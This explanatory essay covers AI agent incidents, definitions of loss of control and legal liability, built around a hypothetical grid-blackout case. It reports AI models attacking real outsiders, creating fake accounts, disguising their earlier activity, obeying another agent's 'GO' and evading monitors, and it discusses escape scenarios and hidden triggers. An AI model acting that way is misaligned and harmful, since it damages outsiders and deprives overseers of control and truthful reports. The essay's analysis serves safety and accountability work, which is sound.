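The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. From July 25 to July 28, it had several models try to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

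In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

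In some runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, so the agent had little or no chance of succeeding within the rules. This mistake can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. In long tasks, an agent works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

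Mythos 5 attacked just as often with the clarifications as without them, and it continued in every replay that included all 16. In 25 further replays, the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three. Yet when they stopped the task and asked Mythos 5 about the plan, and the summary contained at least about four clarifications, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

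By this test, Mythos 5 had the information, but its behaviour didn't match the answer it gave. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked even when they said that attacking would harm real people. For three of the five, the gap between what they said and what they did nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

The bad arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked about the maintainer all favoured continuing with the task, which Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning". In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fictional, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. Anthropic found a similar bias in a separate set of incidents.

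The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while no other model exceeded 8%. Anthropic's later models tried this in at most 1% of runs. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the later models were better at recognising alignment tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in its reasoning the model usually described the results it was seeing as fabricated. All of these tests involved cybersecurity, so they don't measure how often an agent trading electricity would ignore what it had read.

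### A duty to warn, ask or refuse

If an agent can predict a harm that its commander can't, the developer should build the agent to warn the commander and carry on, stop and ask, or refuse.

A warning is enough when the harm is small or the commander has time to prevent it. If the agent's trades may trigger a $200 fee, the agent can warn the trader and keep trading. But if the risk is a blackout at three in the morning, a warning is not enough, because the trader may be asleep.

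It makes sense for an agent to ask first when the commander may not know about a serious harm. Before selling the last of the battery power, the agent could write, "The grid operator has asked for a reserve tonight. If I sell this, the city may lose power. Should I stop?" If the trader tells it to sell anyway, she has consciously taken the risk, so the case is no longer version D. If the agent had told her that a blackout was practically certain, the case would be version B.

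An agent should refuse a step that no answer from the commander could make acceptable, such as breaking into the grid for profit, and it should explain why. A trader who sees only an error message may rephrase the order or try another agent without learning that the plan was dangerous.

How an agent should respond to the same harm can depend on who gave the command. A grid operator who orders an agent to cut off one city to save a region has reasons the agent may not see, so it is better for the agent to ask than to refuse outright. But the operator may have only seconds to act, so a deployer should let him authorise such cuts in advance.

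If an agent asked too many questions, commanders would soon approve everything without reading it. Suppose one plan in 100,000 would cause mass harm, and an agent correctly flags 99% of the dangerous plans but also flags 1% of the safe ones. It would flag about 1,000 safe plans for every dangerous one. The agent should therefore name the harm, the likely victims and the evidence in each question, rather than just say "This action may affect grid stability", so that the trader can tell a real danger from a routine notice.

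The agent also has to get its answer from a human with authority over the task. Other agents can pass on the question, but they should not be able to answer it. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

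Often nobody will be there to answer, especially when the agent is following a standing rule. Stopping is usually the safest default, but it can do harm, for instance if the agent is supplying power to a city in a cold snap. The deployer should decide beforehand what the agent will do while it waits, such as keep a fixed reserve and alert the grid operator.

OpenAI says it is training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. This would address one cause of the July incidents. But the replays of Mythos 5 suggest that teaching a model to recognise harm is not enough, because the model could already recognise it when asked and still went ahead.

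Developers could use this gap by putting the question to a separate copy of the model before any step that could seriously harm outsiders, and blocking the step if the copy predicts harm. Some evidence suggests that outside checks would help. OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company ran it on records of the Hugging Face incident. The company also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

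The agent's account of its work can still mislead a separate copy. The original summaries in the AISI test called real people "personas", and the researchers had to correct this language before their replays. When given few clarifications, Mythos 5 often gave the wrong answer even when asked directly. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. The reviewer should therefore see what the agent read and did, as well as how it described its work.

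### Whether the next commander could have known

Once an incident becomes public, later commanders find it harder to claim that a similar one was unforeseeable. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the Hugging Face break-in as the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. Before July 2026, an organisation without OpenAI's internal warnings could reasonably have thought the danger remote, but that belief is no longer reasonable for an organisation that gives an agent a nearly impossible hacking task, open internet access and no supervision.

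AISI was the first to face this problem. Its test began four days after OpenAI's announcement, and one of its own earlier analyses had found that every model studied sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. AISI now acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access with older models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Willison, who had also reported on the matplotlib incident, was surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access.

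AISI has a reasonable defence. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a system meant to be closed, whereas AISI's had permission to use the internet and never tried to break out of their test environment. AISI had not seen agents try to manipulate real people before. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American, though he had reservations about the lack of purpose-built monitoring. Four days is also a short time to redesign a test. The defence would have been much weaker by the end of August, when several more incidents were public.

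This argument depends on organisations finding and publishing their incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after a configuration error connected them to the internet. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. If it had become public in January, OpenAI and AISI would have had a warning months before their own tests.

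The main objection is that a general warning does not make a particular harm foreseeable. Everyone knows that agents sometimes do unexpected things. If that knowledge were enough, every harm an agent caused would be foreseeable, and no commander could be innocent. The trader could have read every report on the Hugging Face incident and still had no reason to expect her agent to cause a blackout. The July tests also involved hacking tasks with safeguards turned off, whereas she asked an ordinary trading agent to make money.

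Courts have faced a similar problem in negligence cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that the workers' employer was liable, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even if the explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody had known about made the liquid erupt, which injured a worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, because it did not consider the eruption the same kind of accident as a splash, which was foreseeable.

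The outcome in the blackout case also depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. "An agent did something harmful" is too broad to give the trader useful notice, and "an agent disabled this substation on Thursday" is so narrow that nobody could have predicted it. A fairer description of the July incidents is that agents working on difficult tasks with little supervision attacked outside systems they could reach. The blackout fits this description if the trader's agent struggles to meet its profit target and breaks into the grid's control system. If the agent instead causes the blackout by draining the firm's own batteries through ordinary sales, the July incidents do little to show that she should have expected it.

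A general warning can still require general precautions. A builder can put up a net without predicting which tool will fall from the scaffold. The trader's firm can likewise limit which systems the agent can reach, monitor it while it works and make it stop when it can't meet its target lawfully, all without foreseeing a particular attack. If the firm did none of this and the agent attacked the grid, the firm could not excuse itself by saying it had never thought of a blackout.

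How much each person should have known also depends on their position. A company that tests AI models for hacking skills has strong reason to study the July incidents. A trading firm that connects an agent to its accounts should at least read the developer's safety instructions. A trader who uses the agent her firm supplied may reasonably assume that someone has read them. If the firm knew about the danger and left it out of her training, she could be innocent while the firm was negligent or worse.

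## Whether a commanded catastrophe is also a loss of control

In the July 2026 incidents, agents attacked outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack, and many people would call that a loss of control. Version A of the blackout is harder to classify, because the trader controlled the agent and the grid's engineers did not.

### An obedient agent under the main definitions

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but it doesn't specify which humans. The trader can direct her agent and switch it off, so on the simplest reading version A is not a loss of control. The code lists large cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure, as a separate risk, and version A falls under that risk if the agent broke into the grid.

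The answer is less clear if the trader runs an openly published model on her own computer, because the model's developer can't modify or stop her copy. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Because those companies have the duties, it is reasonable to ask whether they, and not only the trader, could have stopped the agent.

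In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly. AI systems must operate "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Version A doesn't qualify, because the trader has control. An earlier edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery were possible but very expensive. The new wording includes such cases.

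Stix and colleagues show how much the two definitions differ using a real case: a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This could be a loss of control under the code, because the agent did not reliably follow directions. It would not be one under the Safety Report, because regaining control was simple. A wiped database can therefore be a loss of control under the code even though a blackout with 60 casualties is not.

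Two American definitions quoted by Stix and colleagues depend on whether the agent broke a rule and whether the outcome was intended. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes an AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". The agent does what the trader, its operator, wants. But if its designers had a rule against attacking power grids, the agent broke it, and the word "or" seems to make that enough to meet the definition. A report from the research organisation RAND refers to failures of oversight that lead to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The trader intended the blackout in version A, so it would count only if someone else's intentions mattered. Version D fits the RAND definition more easily.

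The evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* looks at control from the developer's side. It starts from four kinds of control described by Roman Yampolskiy:

- explicit control, in which the AI system follows direct orders;
- implicit control, in which it interprets orders with common sense;
- intention-based control, in which it works out what the person probably wants;
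- delegated control, in which it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command.

The review defines loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control. Version A might meet that definition if the developer had trained the model to refuse such orders and it obeyed anyway. But the review assesses only losses that no human intended, and only AI systems that seek power and resist correction, so it does not cover an obedient agent.

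Its main finding, that loss of control is "weakly plausible", therefore has little bearing on commanded catastrophes. The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The finding is based on 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025, many of which tested the models in artificial settings that may not resemble real use.

According to the review, a system that reliably pursues its developer's aims may give its users less control, because it can refuse their instructions. In the blackout case, if the trader orders something that the developer has forbidden, the agent can't obey both, so one of them can't direct it.

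### Control for one party and loss for another

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, criticize most writers on the subject for never defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. Under this definition, power over a particular machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. It may not be enough to achieve a goal, just as a great harvest is not enough to feed a farmer who can't cook.

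On this account, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. It has four requirements. The person or group in control must be able to set goals and change them later. They must be able to keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the goals of each part of the system must fit the larger goal.

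In version A the trader meets all four conditions. The grid's engineers may fail just one. They can see the substations going down and they know what to do, but they can't intervene because the agent has locked them out of the controls. Or perhaps they could have coped with two failed substations, but the agent disabled twenty. People at home can't keep their heating or ventilators running, which for some of them is a complete loss of control.

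How much control the developer loses depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer may regain control within minutes of finding out, by closing the trader's account. The state fails to protect the city that night but can still arrest the trader in the morning, and humanity as a whole has lost very little control.

The idea of levels helps explain the other versions. In version D the trader wanted a profit and got one, so she was in control at that level. She presumably also wanted to avoid killing anyone, and at that higher level she had lost control without knowing it. In version C she disabled part of her control loop when she arranged to hear no more about the plan. This loss is strange because she chose it and could have reversed it by asking one question.

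This definition is so broad that it makes loss of control very common. A householder loses control when his home is burgled, as does a farmer when his harvest fails. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed and don't require superintelligent AI. Their definition helps identify who lost what, but it would be a poor trigger for emergency powers because nearly every serious crime would meet it.

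### Orders that lead to a loss of control

Some commanded catastrophes are losses of control even under the Safety Report's strict definition, most clearly when a person orders an agent to escape. Suppose the trader tells her agent to copy itself to rented servers in several countries, pay for them out of its trading profits, and ignore all later instructions, including hers. If the agent succeeds and then blacks out cities, it is carrying out a human command and nobody can stop it.

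Bengio and colleagues allow in the Safety Report that a commanded catastrophe can also be a loss of control. They say that loss of control requires an AI system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance. The tendency usually comes from misalignment, but a person's order can also supply it. That person might act out of malice or a belief that people ought to have less control over AI. Some people may also grow attached to AI systems and want to free them for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues consider it very uncertain how common such motives are, and whether people who have them could direct future systems in this way.

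The 2026 Singapore Consensus treats deliberate release as a pressing concern. Bengio and colleagues cite two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. They report credible fears that some AI systems may soon become like invasive species in cyberspace. A person who deliberately released such a system might be unable to undo the release, and she need not have wanted the damage that followed.

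A small change to the order can change whether control has been lost. If the trader keeps a password that still stops the agent, she has control of it even though the developer and the police do not. If she then dies without telling anyone the password, the agent is outside everyone's control, even though it does exactly what it did the day before.

**Harm that continues after the agent stops.** Suppose the trader orders the blackout, then changes her mind an hour later. The agent stops at once, but the failures it started are already spreading from one substation to the next. She still controls the agent but can no longer control the harm. The definitions in the code and the Safety Report concern control of AI systems, so they would not count this as a loss of control.

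*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the distinction between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. If the agent can't be stopped directly, shutting down every data centre in a region for two days might still stop it, at a cost of billions of dollars. A government could decide to pay that, but the trader couldn't, so control that is impossible for her to regain is only extremely costly for the state to regain.

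The moment she lost control is also debatable. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, she lost it as soon as she gave the order, because she could no longer change her goal. A commander who never had second thoughts would also lose control as soon as she gave the order, but might never find out.

**Orders that the agent exceeds.** An agent may do what it was told and then go further. Suppose the trader orders a one-hour blackout in one district, and the agent keeps the whole city dark for three days because the price stays high. If it stops when she tells it to, she has had trouble directing it but can still shut it down. That may count as a loss of control under the EU code, which requires people to be able to direct an agent and shut it down reliably, but not under the Safety Report. If the agent ignores her and hides on other computers, the case may meet both definitions.

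In this case, the developer loses control when the agent accepts an order to attack the grid, and the trader loses it when the hour ends.

The Safety Report calls loss of control active when an AI system undermines human control, and passive when people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. For an example of the passive kind, suppose a grid company lets agents plan the next day's power supply. Engineers check every plan in the first year, but only one in fifty by the third. By the eighth year, nobody left at the company can run the grid by hand. The agents have obeyed every instruction and can still be switched off, but doing so would black out the city.

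No agent in this story disobeys anyone, and each manager who reduced the checks may have had a sensible reason. Yet regaining control has become extremely costly, so the situation fits the Safety Report's definition of loss of control as worded, although the report's chapter on the subject concentrates on active cases. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* makes a similar point about safety engineering, that a system can become dangerous even when every AI in it operates exactly as trained.

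Something like this may already be happening at AI companies. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to check whether the oversight works. It lists this problem among its research priorities. The grid company got into trouble because it lost the people who could have taken over, not merely because it delegated. Airline passengers also leave every decision about the flight to the crew, but there are two pilots, a control tower, and an investigator if anything goes wrong.

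The table applies three of the definitions to these cases.

| Case | EU code | Safety Report | Evidence review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a harmful order and the commander can stop it | No, if her control is enough | No | Outside its scope |
| The agent obeys an order to escape everyone's control | Yes | Yes, if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Outside its scope, because a human intended it |
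| Nobody can call the order back | Only if the agent itself can't be stopped | Only if stopping the agent is extremely costly or impossible | Outside its scope if a human intended it |
| The agent exceeds the order | Yes, if people can't reliably direct it | Only if it also resists and is extremely hard to stop | Within its scope if the agent seeks power |
| People gradually hand over decisions | Arguably, once they can't safely shut the agents down | Yes by its wording, as a passive loss | Outside its scope |

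### Bengio's definition of rogue AI

Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The definition depends on what the system could do, so it can include a system that has not yet hurt anyone, or one that is perfectly obedient, even though the word "rogue" suggests disobedience.

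Bengio argues that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because the brain is a biological machine. A computer with human learning abilities would generally surpass people, since it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read most of the internet. Someone could therefore build a superintelligent AI with its own goals or goals people gave it. Bengio considers such an AI potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

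He thinks such a system would appear soonest if someone built one to destroy humanity or part of it. Hatred, cults and psychosis already lead some people to violence, but few of them have the means to kill on a huge scale. Building a nuclear bomb takes great wealth and expertise, and the bomb destroys one city or region. If a recipe for rogue AI became public and the hardware became cheap, a single genocidal person might be enough.

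The same definition covers people who mean no harm. In one of Bengio's examples, someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity. It does this because people are the main obstacle and the instructions weren't clear about what counts as harm. In another example, a military AI is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks and comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. The person in the first example is an extreme version of the trader in version D. In the second, the agent exceeds its orders.

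Defining the danger by capability lets a regulator act before anyone gives a harmful order, but it is less useful for explaining an event afterwards. An obedient system powerful enough to kill millions might count as potentially rogue even if its owner used it only to plan bus routes, because the next owner could order something else. That may be a good reason to restrict who can have it, but it would be odd to say the first owner had lost control. The definition would also exclude the blackout unless the agent could do far worse, since 60 people are not a large fraction of humanity.

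Bengio wrote when language models had little or no agency. That has changed, but one of his warnings applies regardless. He warned that even if researchers learned how to build a safe superintelligent AI, everyone would still have to follow the instructions for building it safely.

### Whether to separate misuse from misalignment

Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between a commanded catastrophe and a loss of control is no longer useful. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, he argues that people used to misuse AI as a tool, but that misusing an agent will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. After that, its behaviour will look much as it would if the agent had decided to do harm on its own.

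He also argues that preventing misuse and preventing misalignment require much the same technical work. His examples come in pairs:

- A developer worried about misalignment monitors what AI systems do, and one worried about misuse monitors what users do with them. Much of the equipment is the same.
- A model that has only pretended to be aligned may suddenly change its behaviour, and so may a model in which someone has planted a hidden trigger. In both cases researchers have to find the inputs that cause the change.
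- One AI might send another a hidden message that makes it misbehave, and a person might do the same with a cleverly worded request.

Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. He says that most of the time nobody needs to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

The technical argument is strong. The evidence review independently supports part of it, noting that tests of persuasion and autonomous replication are useful for studying both misuse and loss of control. An agent that can't copy itself to another company's servers can't do so on the trader's orders either.

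But the overlap depends on how developers build their safeguards. A monitor that compares an agent's actions with its user's instructions would catch an agent that exceeded the trader's order, but would approve the blackout in version A, because the trader asked for it. A monitor that looks for attacks on power grids, whatever the instructions, would catch both cases. Ngo's case is a good reason to build more monitors of the second type, but it doesn't show that all work on misalignment will also prevent misuse.

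His proposed category would fit a coup much better than the blackout case, much of which it leaves out. The trader in version B wants money and has no interest in seizing power, and in version D she hasn't knowingly done anything illegitimate.

The strongest reason to keep the classes apart is that they require different responses. The police need to stop the trader if she would order a blackout from any agent she could get, but if the agent would cause one for any trader who asked for a profit, the developer needs to withdraw or repair the model. An investigator could test the agent by having an innocent commander give a copy of it the same kind of task in a simulated grid, then checking whether it attacked the grid.

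Knowing who is in charge of Ngo's coalition matters for the same reason. Arresting the humans may end the attack if they are in charge and the agents still accept an order to stop, but it may change nothing if the agents are in charge. Ngo stresses that threats differ greatly depending on the actor, which supports keeping track of who gives the orders. He says that fear of terrorists with biological weapons is a reason to keep powerful models private, whereas fear of governments with the same weapons might be a reason to publish the models, because open models help with defence.

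The other difference is that perfect obedience would remove only one of the dangers. A perfectly obedient agent would never exceed its orders or resist a shutdown its commander wanted, but it would black out a city or escape everyone's control if she told it to. Suppose instead that agents refused every order to hurt people but also refused to let anyone switch them off. The trader could no longer order a blackout, but nobody could correct the agents if they were ever wrong about what hurts people.

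## Who is responsible

The trader's share of the blame shrinks from version A of the blackout to version D, but nobody else's share automatically grows. If her firm had ignored a report that its agent once tampered with grid equipment, the firm was careless whether she wanted the blackout or had no idea it was coming, although it could more easily blame her in version A.

Compensation is different, because the $700 million in damage is a fixed sum that somebody has to bear. Few traders could pay even 1% of it, so the victims will seek payment from the firm and the developer in every version, including the one in which the trader is a murderer.

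| Version | Commander (the trader) | Deployer (her firm) | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordered it | Guilty of sabotage, and of murder if she wanted the deaths or was practically certain of them | At fault if it let one employee point an agent at the grid unchecked | At fault if reasonable training would have made the model refuse |
| B: knew and did not mind | Guilty of murder if practically certain of deaths | At fault if nobody reviewed plans this dangerous | At fault if reasonable monitoring would have caught the plan |
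| C: avoided finding out | Reckless, or treated as knowing if she was wilfully blind | At fault if it let her switch off the safety alerts | At fault if it made such alerts too easy to switch off |
| D: had no idea | Negligent if she should have known, otherwise blameless | At fault if it knew of the danger and did not tell her | At fault if its tests showed such plans, or should have |

The developer and the firm matter most in version D, where the trader gave an ordinary order. Any fault therefore lies in how the agent came to choose its way of carrying out the order. The developer's training shaped that choice, and the firm decided which systems the agent could reach.

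### Crimes committed through an agent

A person can commit a crime through somebody who doesn't know what he is doing. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, and a small child later gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had never asked the child to do anything.

The *Model Penal Code* has a similar rule for anyone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out the act, if she has the state of mind the crime requires. An AI agent is not a "person" under the code, so the rule doesn't literally apply. Prosecutors hardly need the rule in version A, because they can treat the agent as a tool, like the timer on a bomb.

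This route fails when the commander lacks the required state of mind, since the agent can't supply one. The main US hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, with nobody liable.

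### Employers and their agents

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If the trader was trading for the firm, her victims can probably sue it in versions B and C. Version A is less certain because a court might decide that sabotage was not part of her job. If she was trading with her own money, the firm has a good defence.

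The rule doesn't apply to the blameless form of version D, because it passes on responsibility for a wrong that an employee committed. Here the trader did nothing wrong, and in law the agent can't commit a wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is a useful comparison for deciding what a command covers, but it doesn't recognise computer programs as agents. Its commentary calls them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

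Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. In 2024, Air Canada tried to avoid liability for a discount its chatbot had promised a passenger. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but lost the case.

A developer can also be the agent. A US court let discrimination claims go ahead against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. According to PYMNTS, this could make the vendor directly liable along with the employers.

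### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. These conditions fit the firm that ignored a report about its agent. The developer can also be liable if its tests had shown agents making similar plans.

Opinions differ on how well negligence law fits AI agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly fits traditional tort law, the law of civil wrongs. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he sees distinctive problems only in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties. An agent that trades electricity would be one such complex system. *AI Agents & Liability*, a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, is less optimistic about the law but argues that existing research can help courts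 decide which harms are foreseeable and what precautions are reasonable.

Courts also have to decide how much to expect of users. An article in Lawfare argues that a user's accountability should rise with her ability to make informed decisions about deployment, and that developers should tell her about the risks. On this view, the firm in version D would bear more responsibility than the trader if it had a security team and she had only a screen showing profits. A developer that hid its test results from both would bear more than either. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Agentic AI Part II*, expects claims that developers failed to warn deployers about the risks of autonomous operation.

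A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

The law is harder to apply when agents from several developers act together. Srinivasan (2026) suggests three ways to share liability among the developers: hold each one liable for the full amount, divide it by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears most of it. The presumption would be simple to apply to the chain of agents that disabled a substation in response to a request for a profit, but it would be unfair if the coordinating agent had passed on a harmless request and the third agent had misread it.

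Even clear rules can leave victims without compensation, because negligence requires somebody to have been careless. If the trader, the firm and the developer all took reasonable care, the hospital and the families bear their own losses.

### Product liability

A victim can also sue over a defective product. In the US, the victim would usually claim that the developer designed the model badly or failed to warn of its dangers. To prove a design defect, the victim often has to show that a safer design was feasible, which could mean paying experts to work out how the developer should have trained a model with many possible behaviours.

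US courts have not settled whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would apply product liability to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*. The European Union has already extended its product liability rules to software, including AI, for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It withdrew a separate directive on AI liability, but Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the recent incidents have renewed calls for one.

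Product liability claims are strongest in version D, where an ordinary order produced a disaster. They are weaker in version A, because the agent did what its user wanted, and a product isn't defective just because someone uses it to do harm. The victims would have to argue that the lack of a reliable refusal is itself a defect, like the lack of a safety catch on a gun.

### Strict liability and Weil's proposal

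Strict liability makes a person pay for harm she caused even if she took every reasonable precaution. US courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which remain very risky when everyone is careful and which few people carry out. Using AI agents would be too common to qualify if half the firms in a city did it. Training the most powerful models might still qualify, since only a handful of companies do it.

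*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes holding AI developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. But strict liability alone doesn't deter the worst disasters, because no company could pay for one, and after a big enough disaster there might be no courts. Weil would therefore make developers pay for those risks in advance, by adding punitive damages to smaller cases that arise from the same danger.

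Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a blackout that its developer can pay for, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a related catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. Since the developer would pay only in the 1% of cases where the blackout happens, punitive damages would have to be $1 billion to cover that expected cost, on top of compensation for the blackout. Weil would award these punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness, and would require developers to carry insurance.

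The scheme would give a developer reason to fix a danger that no judge or regulator had thought of. However, the award depends on the one-in-a-million figure. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the right award would be $10 billion, and a jury would have no good way to choose between the two estimates. The scheme also needs a smaller disaster to happen first. If a model caused no harm before the catastrophe, its developer would never pay punitive damages.

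### Risky agents and medieval dogs

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose determining fault by judging an AI system's conduct against objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of asking what the system meant. The people and companies behind the system would answer for the result. Where a law requires intention, courts could presume that the system intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Ayres and Balkin's guiding idea is that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

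This approach would help the victims in version D. If the agent had read the grid operator's request for a reserve and sold the power anyway, a court could compare it with a human broker who did the same. The broker would have been careless, so the firm would pay, even if the trader was blameless. The approach is less suited to criminal law, because a presumption about what a program "intended" is a poor reason to send a person to prison.

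A 2026 proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, sorts AI systems much as medieval English law sorted animals. The categories depend on how risky a system is and whether anyone can answer for it (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an openly published model that thousands of people have modified |
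| High risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Dog owners pay for the harm their dogs do, whether the dog is a Pomeranian or a pit bull, but pit bulls need closer regulation. People also treated wild animals differently by species, mostly tolerating foxes but killing wolves.

Under the proposal, the trader's agent is a "pit bull" because it can black out a city and has an owner. If she orders it to escape everyone's control, it becomes a "wolf", but she is still to blame for releasing it. Farrar compares the Hugging Face break-in to the wolf scenario, but by the proposal's own test the agents seem to have been escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI identified them as its own within days and can afford to pay.

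The old law also had a rule that fits the four versions well. The keeper of a tame animal was liable for an attack only if he knew the animal was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild one was liable whether he knew or not. A trading firm could say in 2024 that it had no reason to think its agent was dangerous, but the incidents of July 2026 have made that harder to say.

### Command responsibility

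Military law has long dealt with superiors who did not order a crime but should have stopped it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes them criminally responsible only if they had effective control over the people who committed the crime and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it to the authorities.

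The article sets different knowledge tests for military and civilian superiors. A military commander is responsible if he knew of the crimes or "should have known" in the circumstances. A civilian superior is responsible only if he knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that his subordinates were committing crimes or about to do so. For a civilian, the crimes must also concern activities within his effective responsibility and control. A general in the position of the trader in version D could therefore be guilty through negligence, but a minister could not. The minister might be guilty if he had thrown away the warnings, as the trader does in some forms of version C.

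Article 28 fits commanders of AI agents badly, because it applies only if a subordinate has committed one of the court's crimes, and those generally require intent and knowledge. Suppose a colonel tells an agent to weaken an enemy's air defences, and it attacks a hospital's power supply. The agent has no criminal mind, so it has committed no crime for the colonel to answer for under article 28. Another article would cover the colonel if he had ordered the attack himself, but article 28 is meant for cases where the commander gave no such order.

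The required measures don't fit an agent either. The colonel can switch it off, but he can't send it for trial. He also doesn't control it the way he controls soldiers, whom he can train and discipline. The developer did most of the agent's training, perhaps years before he received it.

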